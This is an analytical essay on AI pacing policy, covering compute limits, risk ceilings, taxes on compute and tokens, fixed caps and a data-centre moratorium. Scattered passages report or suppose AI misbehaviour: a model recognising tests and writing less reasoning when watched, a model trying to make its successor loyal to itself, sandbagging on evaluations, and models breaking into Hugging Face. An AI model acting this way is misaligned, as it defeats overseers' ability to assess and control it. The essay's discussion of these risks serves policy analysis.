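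Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on improving future ones. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Ninety days is a third of the lag that AI Futures Project has in mind.

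Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer of 14 days so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If self-improving AI took six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total twelve weeks. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and said it could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The wait may be more useful for testing the procedure than for slowing development.

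### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project ranks a different rule above all of these. The government would set a maximum level of risk that every company must stay below. Several independent organisations, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk of a company's planned activities over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that permanently ends human control.

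As an example, the group suggests limiting the risk of an irreversible AI takeover to roughly 1% a month. The example covers the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In it, three companies are at the frontier, and assessors expect the period to last 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of takeover. They think good regulation could lower the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

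The group gives these inputs without the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)^54, which has to equal 60%:

*r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094

That is 0.94% a month for each company. The same calculation for a 75% chance of takeover gives about 2.5% a month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by nearly two thirds.

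This calculation assumes the dangerous period lasts as long as it would at full speed, but the ceiling would probably slow companies down. If the period lasted a year longer, three companies at exactly 1% a month would run a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each would have to stay below about 0.6% a month. Because a monthly limit allows more total risk the longer the period lasts, assessors would also need to track the running total.

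AI Futures Project acknowledges that a 1% risk each month is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group still thinks companies would struggle to meet its limit during such rapid change. It also expects risk to rise over the period, so the highest monthly limit would have to be above the average.

### Why the group prefers it to a compute share

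The speed of progress is only a proxy for danger. Suppose a company catches its best model trying to make the next one loyal to itself. Under a compute limit, the company could keep using that model within its allowance. Under a risk ceiling, assessors would raise their estimate of the risk, and the company would have to withdraw the model or reduce the risk another way. A ceiling also rewards companies for choosing safer methods that need, say, ten times as much compute, and it lets them go faster when they can show that doing so is safe.

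A constant compute share also adds most of its delay too early. Suppose four successive improvements would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months at full speed, because each new model speeds up research on the next. A limit that halves the speed throughout adds another 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. (These numbers are illustrative, not AI Futures Project's projections.) More than half of the delay comes during the first improvement, while the models are still fairly weak, and only one month comes during the last. AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when mistakes are most dangerous and the models can help most with safety research. It projects that the nine-month lag would do this somewhat better than the compute shares, slowing progress less at low capability levels and more at high ones.

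All this depends on assessors who can tell how dangerous a model is, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that when outside testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, it could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Averaging several assessors' estimates would help little if they all relied on tests that the model recognises.

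Companies would also press the assessors for lower estimates. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. AI Futures Project shares much of this worry and adds that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder with a compute limit that applies to everyone. Monthly limits may also fail to account for research that pays off only years later. The group therefore considers the ceiling the best rule if the government carries it out well, and would use the cruder limits until the government can do so.

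### When a slow year calls for opposite actions

A counter-cyclical rule loosens when progress slows, whereas felipecalerof's limits and the risk ceiling loosen when preparation is good enough. The two approaches would lead to the same action in many situations, for example when progress is fast and nobody is ready for it.

The two approaches would diverge if, for example, the leading models gained 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index after gaining 15 the year before. Suppose also that the models could already do most AI research, and that testers had just found that they behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. A counter-cyclical authority would see a plateau and lower its sector-wide requirements. An authority following felipecalerof would keep the research cap where it was or even lower it, because the models would be inside the critical window and the main safety problem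 would have become worse. Loosening the cap would let companies use the extra compute to move past the window before anyone had solved that problem.

The opposite conflict can also arise. If researchers found a reliable way to supervise these models just before a new surge, the counter-cyclical authority would tighten its requirements while the other authority approved safety cases and raised the caps.

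The choice depends on what makes AI dangerous. If institutions can adapt to almost anything given time, speed is the problem and a slow year is safer. If some models remain dangerous until somebody solves a particular technical problem, a slow year helps only if people use it to solve that problem. Both are probably true to some extent, and the designs partly reflect this. Under Mehta's system, a model with a high enough score stays in the strictest tier even in a plateau, although that tier's requirements may fall. In felipecalerof's design, fast growth is one reason to start braking.

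In an August 2026 report, the Washington think tank IFP makes a proposal that is less tied to booms and slumps. It would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, to safety research or to making society more resilient. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster than today under this arrangement, so a surge alone wouldn't trigger the government's response. IFP wants the government to prepare such guidelines but doesn't recommend applying them now.

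AI Futures Project's compute shares come closer to a counter-cyclical rule than its risk ceiling does. The group expects the shares to tighten as progress speeds up, but does not say when officials would relax them. It would relax the risk ceiling if China sped up, which could loosen American limits during a worldwide surge.

The greatest practical weakness of waiting for preparation is that nobody has a way to measure it. Officials could declare the work done too early under pressure, or never declare it done out of caution. felipecalerof accepts that new critical windows may keep appearing, which might make a permanent speed limit necessary. He also mentions holding the brake until progress levels off for natural reasons, such as physical limits on training. In that one case, his brake would come off in a slump, as a counter-cyclical brake does.

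### Finding out what the chips are doing

Any limit on research compute gives companies a reason to call their research something else. felipecalerof would start by subtracting a company's inference compute from all the compute it owns to get a rough figure for research. He would count actual FLOP, including failed runs, because spending and chip-hours are easier to manipulate. But this check fails if the company has labelled research as inference.

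A developer could do an important part of its research outside the limit with the help of a friendly customer. The customer would buy access to the model, have it produce and grade thousands of practice problems, and send the best ones back as training data. All of this would count as serving a customer. The developer could also train on the records of what ordinary customers did with its models.

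AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or other data retained from external inference. For doubtful cases, felipecalerof proposes counting compute as research if the results benefit the company's research and the company either controls the compute or pays for it through someone else's service. This principle covers a developer that rents a rival's model to generate data, but it could miss a customer that spends its own money and sells the results. The ban on outside data would catch that case, so the two rules work better together than separately.

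A company could also get around a yearly cap by splitting in two. Each half would get its own allowance unless the authority added related companies together, as felipecalerof says it must. A minimum share is less vulnerable to this, because 30% of each half adds up to 30% of the whole. A limit on single runs helps against false labels, since one enormous training run is much harder to disguise as customer service than thousands of small experiments are.

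Measuring capability would allow a different kind of cheating, in which a developer trains its models to do badly on tests of AI research so that officials don't tighten its limits. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a copy of the model on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, meaning how poorly they predict text before developers train them further. This could be a useful cross-check, but it would miss improvements from the later training.

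For most of this, the proposals rely on auditors who work inside the companies almost like employees. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors too. AI systems could do some of the auditing, since the company can protect its secrets by wiping their memories afterwards.

METR already has roughly this kind of access at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators too. thezvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. A reader of AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that a company can also withdraw voluntary access as soon as an audit would restrict its training. Another reader contrasted this with banking, where the law gives examiners access and banks can't really refuse them. The reliance on voluntary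 access seems to be the most serious weakness in the enforcement plans, and better measurement would not fix it.

### The missing legal authority

AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down today with little setup. One of the same readers disagreed, arguing that no existing law mentions limits on compute or training runs, and that the Defense Production Act, the most likely candidate, exists to make factories produce more, not less. He estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that officials had already restricted AI companies that summer without a specific law. But an emergency order to withhold a model is much simpler than a system that measures research compute every month, so these examples are weak evidence of how fast anyone could build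 such a system.

The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would provide a small part of the authority needed for these limits. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, it would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. IFP reports that developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. IFP would let companies choose whether to disclose how they divide their compute, although any limit on research compute would require that information.

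Amodei's proposed legislation is closer to a limit that depends on safety preparation. As InfoCom describes it, the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities exceeded set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay came during a record investment boom, but the reason Anthropic gave was unfinished work on protecting its models from theft and improving their alignment, not the speed of the industry.

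## The case for taxes on compute and deployment that vary with conditions

A government can also slow AI by making it more expensive. A tax lets each company decide how much compute is worth buying at the higher price, so officials don't have to approve safety cases or divide a company's chips into permitted shares. But officials only find out how much compute companies still buy after they set the price.

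A tax slows different activities depending on what it applies to. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a year: 600 to serve outside customers and 400 for research, including 40 for the final training runs of new models. A tax on final training runs would cover only those 40 units. A tax on data-centre services would cover all 1,000, however they were used. A tax on token sales would cover only the 600 units that serve customers.

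### Bills that tax data centres

Most of the proposals in the US Congress would tax data centres, mainly to raise revenue. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released draft legislation on 23 October 2026. According to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would impose an excise tax (a tax on one kind of good or activity) on data-centre operators, withdraw several of their tax breaks, and use the money to help workers.

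The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), an August white paper, proposes taxing operators' gross receipts, or revenue before costs, at a "low single-digit rate". The October draft leaves the rate open but makes it higher for data centres that serve hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

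A tax on receipts would normally miss research compute, because a company makes no sale when it trains models in its own data centre. The staff therefore propose that large operators pay tax on their actual receipts or on a minimum figure, whichever is higher. The minimum is the sum of part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as electricity, and a profit markup. It makes the proposal close to a general tax on compute.

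The same rule would make the tax slightly pro-cyclical. Take a data centre with a minimum of $1 billion and a tax rate of 3%. In a boom it sells services for $1.5 billion and pays $45 million, or 3% of its receipts. In a slump its sales drop to $600 million, but it still pays on the $1 billion, so it owes $30 million, or 5% of its receipts. (This example is illustrative. The staff are considering a limited credit for operators that move between the two calculations, which would soften the effect.)

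The tax rate in the white paper does not vary with a cycle, and the staff write that the tax will not end data-centre development. The spending side of Wyden's plan is counter-cyclical, however, because his companion bill would pay unemployment benefits for longer during downturns.

Other senators have similar aims. Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax that rises with a data centre's energy use, so that the gains from AI reach more people (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). The tax would raise more in a boom because there would be more data centres to tax, but Warren has not tied the rate to booms and slumps. Ruben Gallego proposes a tax of 10% of gross revenue, the highest definite rate so far. Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would tax away any incentives that data centres receive from state and local governments.

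Several bills would also end bonus depreciation for data centres, a tax break that lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over several years. Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* is the narrowest of them. Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002 to revive investment after a recession, so it could in principle withdraw the break in an AI investment boom and restore it in a slump. But withdrawing it would do little to slow investment. By a rough calculation, with a corporate tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, spreading the deduction evenly over five years adds only about 3% to the cost of a chip.

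These taxes have become more likely since the November elections, which will make Wyden the committee's chairman. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that 52 of 53 local ballot measures went in favour of limiting data centres, and that Democrats would need only a few Republican votes in the Senate. Akin is a law firm that advises clients on such risks, but its guess that Congress will first remove tax breaks seems sensible, since members of both parties already support that. Warner's bill would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, about 4% of what the four big spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone.

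### A surcharge on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax at the other end of the supply chain. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes the government 10 cents. They worry that governments will lose income-tax revenue as AI replaces workers. They would collect the tax in the customer's country, so that countries without AI companies of their own also get a share.

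An AI company knows how many tokens its model has really produced, while outsiders see only the answers. It could charge customers for one number and report a smaller one to the tax office. It could also secretly substitute a cheaper model or misstate the hidden tokens that a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the reports in three stages:

1. The provider compares the company's figures with its own logs, without access to the model's internal workings.
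2. If that fails, the company pays a standard amount for its type of model, based on average use.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its answers.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now auditors would have to go straight to the third. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a percentage tax depends on the bill rather than the number of tokens, and tax offices already know how to compare a seller's invoices with its customers' records. Companies that run open-weight models (which anyone may download) on their own machines are harder to tax, because they send no bill.

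The tax would do little to slow job losses. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, because economists generally advise against taxing inputs. This exemption would cover a company that replaces its accountants with AI.

A percentage tax also weakens as prices fall. The paper argues that a token tax is steadier than a tax on FLOP, because a developer that halves the operations behind each answer would halve its FLOP tax but still owe the same token tax. Because the paper defines the token tax as a percentage tax, this holds only if the developer keeps its price the same. If it passes the saving on to customers, the token tax falls as well.

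Irwin and colleagues suggest that the tax could apply only to companies with profits above some threshold. Companies that fell below it in a slump would presumably stop paying, which would make the tax mildly counter-cyclical.

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was new, thezvi objected to a proposal to tax use through a small fixed charge on every request to a model. He argued that the charge would reward companies for getting as much as possible out of each request, and so encourage them to train the most powerful models they can. He preferred a tax on training runs, at a rate that rises with their size.

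A percentage surcharge avoids the problem with fixed charges, but like any tax on sales, it does not cover a developer's use of its own models. It makes serving customers less profitable, which gives the developer a reason to move chips into research. In the longer run, lower sales leave less money for research, as felipecalerof points out. Either effect could be larger, so a token tax on its own is an unreliable way to slow the development of new models.

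### A deployment tax that rises with capability

felipecalerof's deployment tax is the only one of these designed to slow the loss of jobs. The rate would rise with the capability of the AI system, on the assumption that weak systems mostly help workers while powerful ones replace them. He isn't sure the assumption is right and would let the evidence decide. If job losses follow how much AI companies use, whatever its capability, he would switch to a flat rate. If even very capable systems don't replace workers, he would drop the tax.

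Open-weight models limit how high the tax rate can go. Suppose, for illustration, that a job costs $4 with a commercial model and $6 with an open-weight model on the customer's own machines. Once the tax on the commercial model exceeds 50%, the customer saves money by switching, and the government loses both the revenue and its ability to slow deployment. Officials would also need to rank models by capability, and felipecalerof admits that measures such as the compute behind each answer are imperfect.

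| Proposal | What it taxes | Main purpose | Does the rate vary with a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's draft | Data-centre receipts | Revenue | No |
| Warren's excise | Data centres, by energy use | Revenue | No |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens at the point of sale | Revenue | No, but a profit threshold could have a similar effect |
| thezvi | Training runs, by size | Slowing | No |
| felipecalerof | Deployment, by capability | Slowing | It can, with evidence of job losses |

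felipecalerof would also tax research compute below his yearly cap, and he says that this rate could change with new evidence. Nobody has published an actual schedule that ties an AI tax rate to a measured boom.

### How long a tax delays progress

The effect of a tax on compute is easiest to see if companies keep their budgets the same. Suppose frontier compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. A 100% tax doubles the price, so the same budget buys half as much. Growth then continues at the old rate from this lower level, and compute runs behind its untaxed path by the time it takes to double:

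delay = ln(1 + tax rate) / ln 5 = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months.

The same formula gives these delays for other rates, if buyers bear the whole tax:

| Tax rate | Delay |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1 week |
| 10% | 3 weeks |
| 100% | 5 months |
| 900% | 17 months |

These illustrative calculations measure the delay in compute, which may differ from the delay in capabilities. How much companies would cut their purchases depends on the price elasticity of demand. Still, the table suggests that Wyden's tax would hardly slow developers, as his staff intend, and that even Gallego's rate would delay them by less than a month.

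After ten years, a one-off 100% tax would still have delayed compute by only five months. To slow the growth itself, the government has to keep raising the rate. Cutting growth from fivefold to fourfold a year requires the taxed price to rise by a quarter every year, so the tax rate would be 25% after one year, 56% after two and about 830% after ten.

A counter-cyclical tax has to come down in slumps, and when it returns to zero, so does the delay it causes, so it can only make growth smoother. Suppose that without a tax, compute would grow by a factor of 10 in a boom year and 2.5 in the slow year that followed. If the government raised the tax from zero to 100% during the boom and removed it during the slow year, compute would grow by a factor of 5 in each. Either way, it would grow by a factor of 25 over the two years.

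Smoother growth helps if speed is the danger, but it hardly delays the arrival of any particular level of capability.

### When a cap works better than a tax

Economists' standard way of choosing between a tax and a cap comes from Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper "Prices vs. Quantities". If a regulator knew exactly how much companies would buy at every price, the two would be equivalent. In practice, the regulator has to guess how much companies value an extra unit. If the guess is wrong, the quantity changes too much under a tax and too little under a cap.

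Which mistake is worse depends on two slopes. Let *b* be how quickly an extra unit of compute loses its value to companies as they use more, and *h* how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises. With straight lines, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ² × (*b* − *h*) / 2*b*²

where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about what compute is worth to companies. If harm rises steeply (*h* is larger than *b*), the result is negative and the cap is better. Otherwise the tax is better.

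Suppose an unexpected boom makes every unit of compute worth $12 more. With *b* = 1 and *h* = 3, companies should ideally use 3 more units, because beyond that another unit would add more harm than value. They use 12 more under a fixed tax, which is 9 too many, and no extra units under a cap, which is 3 too few. With the slopes reversed, the ideal increase is still 3, but companies use just 4 more under the tax, so the tax comes closer than the cap.

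felipecalerof applies the same idea to AI. Catastrophic risks may jump at some level of capability, which favours a cap, whereas unemployment probably grows more smoothly with deployment, which favours a tax. It's also hard to use a tax to prevent training runs above 10^27 FLOP, because officials would have to guess what such a run is worth to the company that wants it most.

The example also shows why a tax rate should vary. If officials noticed the boom at once and raised the tax by $9 in the steep case or $3 in the gentle one, companies would use exactly 3 more units in both cases. So a tax that rises by the right amount in a boom works better than a fixed tax or a fixed cap, as long as the signal is quick and accurate. If the signal comes late, a cap is safer when harm rises steeply, because it limits use even if no one has noticed the boom.

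Another advantage of taxes is normally that the most valuable uses continue while companies give up the least valuable ones. For research compute, this could be a drawback. The company closest to building AI that improves itself may be willing to pay the most, and felipecalerof acknowledges that its research could also be the most dangerous. He is similarly wary of tradable permits because a FLOP at a leading developer isn't interchangeable with one at a startup, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from.

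### Tying the rate to a signal

A schedule could adjust the rate without a vote in the legislature each time. One for research compute might use the points that the best model gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index over the past year. With a normal gain of about 15 points, it could look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Points gained in the past year | Tax on research compute | Compute that an unchanged budget buys |
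|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 to 15 | 25% | 80% |
| 15 to 20 | 50% | 67% |
| 20 to 25 | 100% | 50% |
| Over 25 | 200% | 33% |

Steps like these give companies a strong reason to stay just below each boundary, perhaps by holding back a model for a few weeks. A formula such as ten percentage points of tax for every index point above 10 would work better. The government could update the rate every quarter and limit the size of each change.

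If the tax falls on buying chips, companies that expect a higher rate would stock up beforehand to avoid it. It is better to tax computing operations as companies carry them out, because stockpiling chips then gives no tax advantage. Companies could still hurry to finish a training run before the end of the quarter.

The schedule could also create its own cycle. Suppose a surge pushes the tax to 100%, and progress then slows until the rate falls to 25%. The same budget now buys 60% more compute, so progress speeds up and the index shows a new surge caused by the tax cut. Lowering the tax slowly would dampen these swings, but it would also keep the tax high for longer in a slump.

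The deployment tax would need a signal that follows adoption, such as unemployment or hiring in the occupations where companies use AI most.

### The macroeconomic case for slower deployment

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes how fast adoption of AI could harm the whole economy, including the companies that adopt it. A company that replaces staff with AI saves money, but the people it dismisses spend less. Other companies then sell less and replace more of their own staff to protect their profits. Each company's decision makes sense on its own, because most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies. AI also creates new work, which counteracts this spiral.

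Which effect wins depends on speed. If new work appears faster than AI displaces old work, workers' share of national income holds steady or grows. If displacement is somewhat faster, the share settles at a lower level. Above a critical rate of growth in AI capability, the spiral feeds on itself and the share collapses. Chen gives the critical rate as

*g*\* = *f*′ × (1 − β*c*) / β*c* × (1 + ρ / (*d* × *f*′))

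Here *c* is the share of each extra dollar of wages that workers spend, and β is how strongly falling profits push companies to use more AI. The term *f*′ is how much displacement rises when capabilities grow faster, ρ is the rate at which new work appears, and *d* is the share of automatable tasks that companies have automated.

In Chen's simulations, capability growth of 20% a year lowers consumption by 5 to 12% over a decade, compared with about 5% in the recession of 2007–09. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen parameter values. The typical run was harmless, but demand fell short by more than 30% in about 14% of runs. That share depends on which values Chen allowed, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

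Chen's threshold is unreliable. With Chen's own values (*c* = 0.85, β = 0.30, *f*′ = 0.15), the formula gives a threshold of about 44% a year, even before counting new work. Yet Chen describes 40% growth as explosive. The proof in the main text also seems to have a sign error, since in its equation stronger displacement makes the economy more stable. The spiral may still be real, but governments should not use this formula to set a tax rate.

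Chen's assumptions make a crisis more likely, as they should in a stress test. He assumes that owners of capital spend only 15 cents of an extra dollar, while the estimates he cites are 30 to 40 cents, and he says that more realistic values would weaken the spiral. The evidence from wages is also thin. Across 22 groups of occupations, pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But pay in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the additional slowdown is not statistically significant. There was no clear effect on employment.

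Chen simulates quick transfers to households, not slower deployment, as the remedy, so the case for a deployment tax has to come from the model's mechanism. A tax would lower *d*. In a simple version of the model, with 20% capability growth and Chen's values, new work would initially keep up with displacement only if companies automated no more than about 17% of the tasks that AI could do. Chen expects them to approach 80%. After ten years, new work would appear twice as fast, and companies could automate about 34%. This illustrative calculation leaves out the spiral and assumes that displacement rises in proportion to capability growth. It suggests a tax that starts high and falls gradually as new kinds of work appear.

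A deployment tax would also have a drawback in this model. If AI makes goods cheaper, wages buy more, which offsets some of the lost income. A tax that keeps AI expensive weakens that offset, although the government could return the tax revenue to workers.

A tax that rose with AI adoption could also rise at the wrong time. In Chen's spiral, companies adopt AI faster when their sales fall, so the tax would go up even in an ordinary recession. An increase would be right if layoffs due to AI were driving the recession, but it would be hard to defend to companies that were already struggling, and officials might not know which kind of recession they were in.

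### Revenue, neutrality and moving abroad

The best-known objection to taxing AI is that a tax can't both slow AI and raise much money. Gordon and Patel make this argument in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so it can raise a lot of money only if companies keep using AI almost as much as before.

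If companies kept their budgets fixed, a 100% tax would halve the compute they bought and give the government half of everything they spent, so it would both limit compute and raise revenue. The more companies cut their budgets in response, the more these goals conflict, because the government collects less. Someone who mainly wants to limit compute can accept this, since a smaller tax base is a sign that the tax is working. It is a bigger problem for Wyden and Warren, who want dependable revenue.

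Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital, where they expect much of the gain from AI to end up. They are probably right if the goal is revenue, since such a tax doesn't depend on how anyone defines a data centre or a token. But it would do little to slow AI in particular.

Revenue from a counter-cyclical tax would be especially unsteady, because the tax would apply a high rate to a large base in a boom and raise very little in a slump. A government could save the money raised in booms and spend it when workers lose their jobs. In this respect, a tax is more like the bank capital buffer than a cap on compute is.

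Another group of critics wants the tax code to treat AI like everything else. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, found this neutrality to be a common theme among experts from across the political spectrum. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that even a low single-digit tax on revenue could push the total tax on data centres above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. This is possible where margins are thin. If a data centre makes $5 of profit on every $100 of receipts, a 3% tax on receipts takes $3 of that $5 before any other tax. The burden would be heaviest in a slump, which is a good reason for a counter-cyclical tax to fall on something other than receipts, or at least to drop to zero in bad years.

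Neutrality, the principle that taxes shouldn't distort the market, is a weaker argument against a tax meant to slow AI. felipecalerof says the tax should distort the market, because companies don't otherwise pay for the risks they create. Whether that justifies a tax depends on how large those risks are.

The Tax Foundation warns that ending full first-year deductions for data centres may drive AI investment overseas. A tax at the point of sale is less exposed to this risk, because a customer in Ohio would pay the same tax whether the servers were in Texas or Norway. A tax on research compute lacks this protection, because companies can move research abroad without customers noticing. Wyden's staff have planned a withholding tax for data centres in space, but have not yet decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve Americans.

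## The case for fixed limits, and the case for none

Mehta's requirements and felipecalerof's caps can both loosen, though for different reasons. Some authors want a limit that stays in place whatever the industry is doing, and others want no limit.

### Hard caps on compute

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. They decided against tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Officials can also count FLOP before a model has learned to do anything dangerous.

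*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, suggests capping the total computation that goes into any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second. Roughly 100,000 chips could reach that speed together if each performed 10^15 operations a second. The speed limit matters because a moderately capable system can do years of work in days if it runs fast enough.

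Aguirre wants these limits to be "as unambiguous as possible" so that the United States and China could each check that the other was complying. Suppose instead that the cap moved every quarter with an index of AI progress, and American inspectors found a months-long Chinese training run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP. The two governments would have to agree on which quarter's cap applied and whether the index had been calculated correctly. With a fixed cap, they would only have to agree on the size of the run.

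A fixed cap also restrains companies more in a boom than in a slump, without anyone having to measure the cycle. Suppose a company may use 100 units of compute. If it wants 150 in a boom, it must do without 50. If it wants only 80 in a slump, the cap doesn't restrain it, and raising the cap to 130 would make no difference. Loosening the cap in a slump matters only if companies still want more than it allows. That could easily happen with AI, because demand for compute has grown so fast that it might exceed the cap even in a slow year.

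Fixed caps would have to change as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25×10^26 within three years to keep the same models out of reach. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold when a model matches the previous best results with less compute. Aguirre also calls his numbers adjustable, and he concedes that compute could eventually become largely irrelevant. So even a fixed limit needs officials who can judge AI progress, and rival governments could dispute their judgement too, although these officials would normally only lower the cap.

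### Does a slump make a dangerous model safer?

Advocates of fixed limits can argue that a fall in spending does not make existing models less capable. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would be just as good at breaking into computers if OpenAI's revenue halved.

This is true of the model itself, but the danger also depends on the model's surroundings. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous once defenders have used it, or one like it, to fix them. A slump might give defenders time to fix the flaws, but it could also increase the danger, since a developer short of money may lay off security staff or sell access to customers it would once have turned away.

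The argument is stronger for new models. Suppose the government raises a training cap from 10^27 to 3×10^27 FLOP in a slump and lowers it again in the next boom. Any model that a company trained in between would still exist, and if thieves had copied it, the company couldn't undo that in the way a bank can rebuild its capital after a slump. Aguirre warns that a capability is extremely hard to withdraw once it has spread, and that a company that has paid for a powerful system will be under great pressure to use it.

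This is probably the best reason not to loosen a training cap in a slump. It is a weaker reason not to relax testing requirements or cut a tax, because a government can raise those again, although lowering them also lets companies build new models sooner. Aguirre's cap partly addresses the problem because it covers running models as well as training them. He describes chips that need a new licence after a certain number of operations. An authority could shut a model down by refusing the licence, unless someone had moved a copy to other chips.

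### A moratorium that only Congress could end

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that would stop companies from building AI data centres in the United States or upgrading existing ones. It covers any site where companies develop or run AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

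The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities around them.

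Even then, construction could resume only if one of these laws expressly ended the moratorium. A slump would satisfy none of the conditions. Some are so broad that opponents could always claim Congress had not met them. In practice, therefore, the moratorium would end when a majority wanted it to.

The bill would freeze the number of data centres but would not restrict how companies use them. A developer could still move its existing chips from serving customers to research, the activity that worries most of the writers who want to slow AI development.

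The Associated Press's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The November elections improved the bill's chances somewhat, but Akin expects Democrats to hold at most 55 or 56 Senate seats, far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump.

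### Local opposition as an accidental brake

Towns, counties and states have stopped many data centres on their own. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimates how much investment local opposition has blocked or delayed. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives the project's early figures, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) give later ones.

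| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Another firm, Heatmap Pro, counts only cancellations. It found that at least $260 billion of data center projects were canceled in the first nine months of 2026, half of that in the last three, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of the projects that met local opposition this year were canceled.

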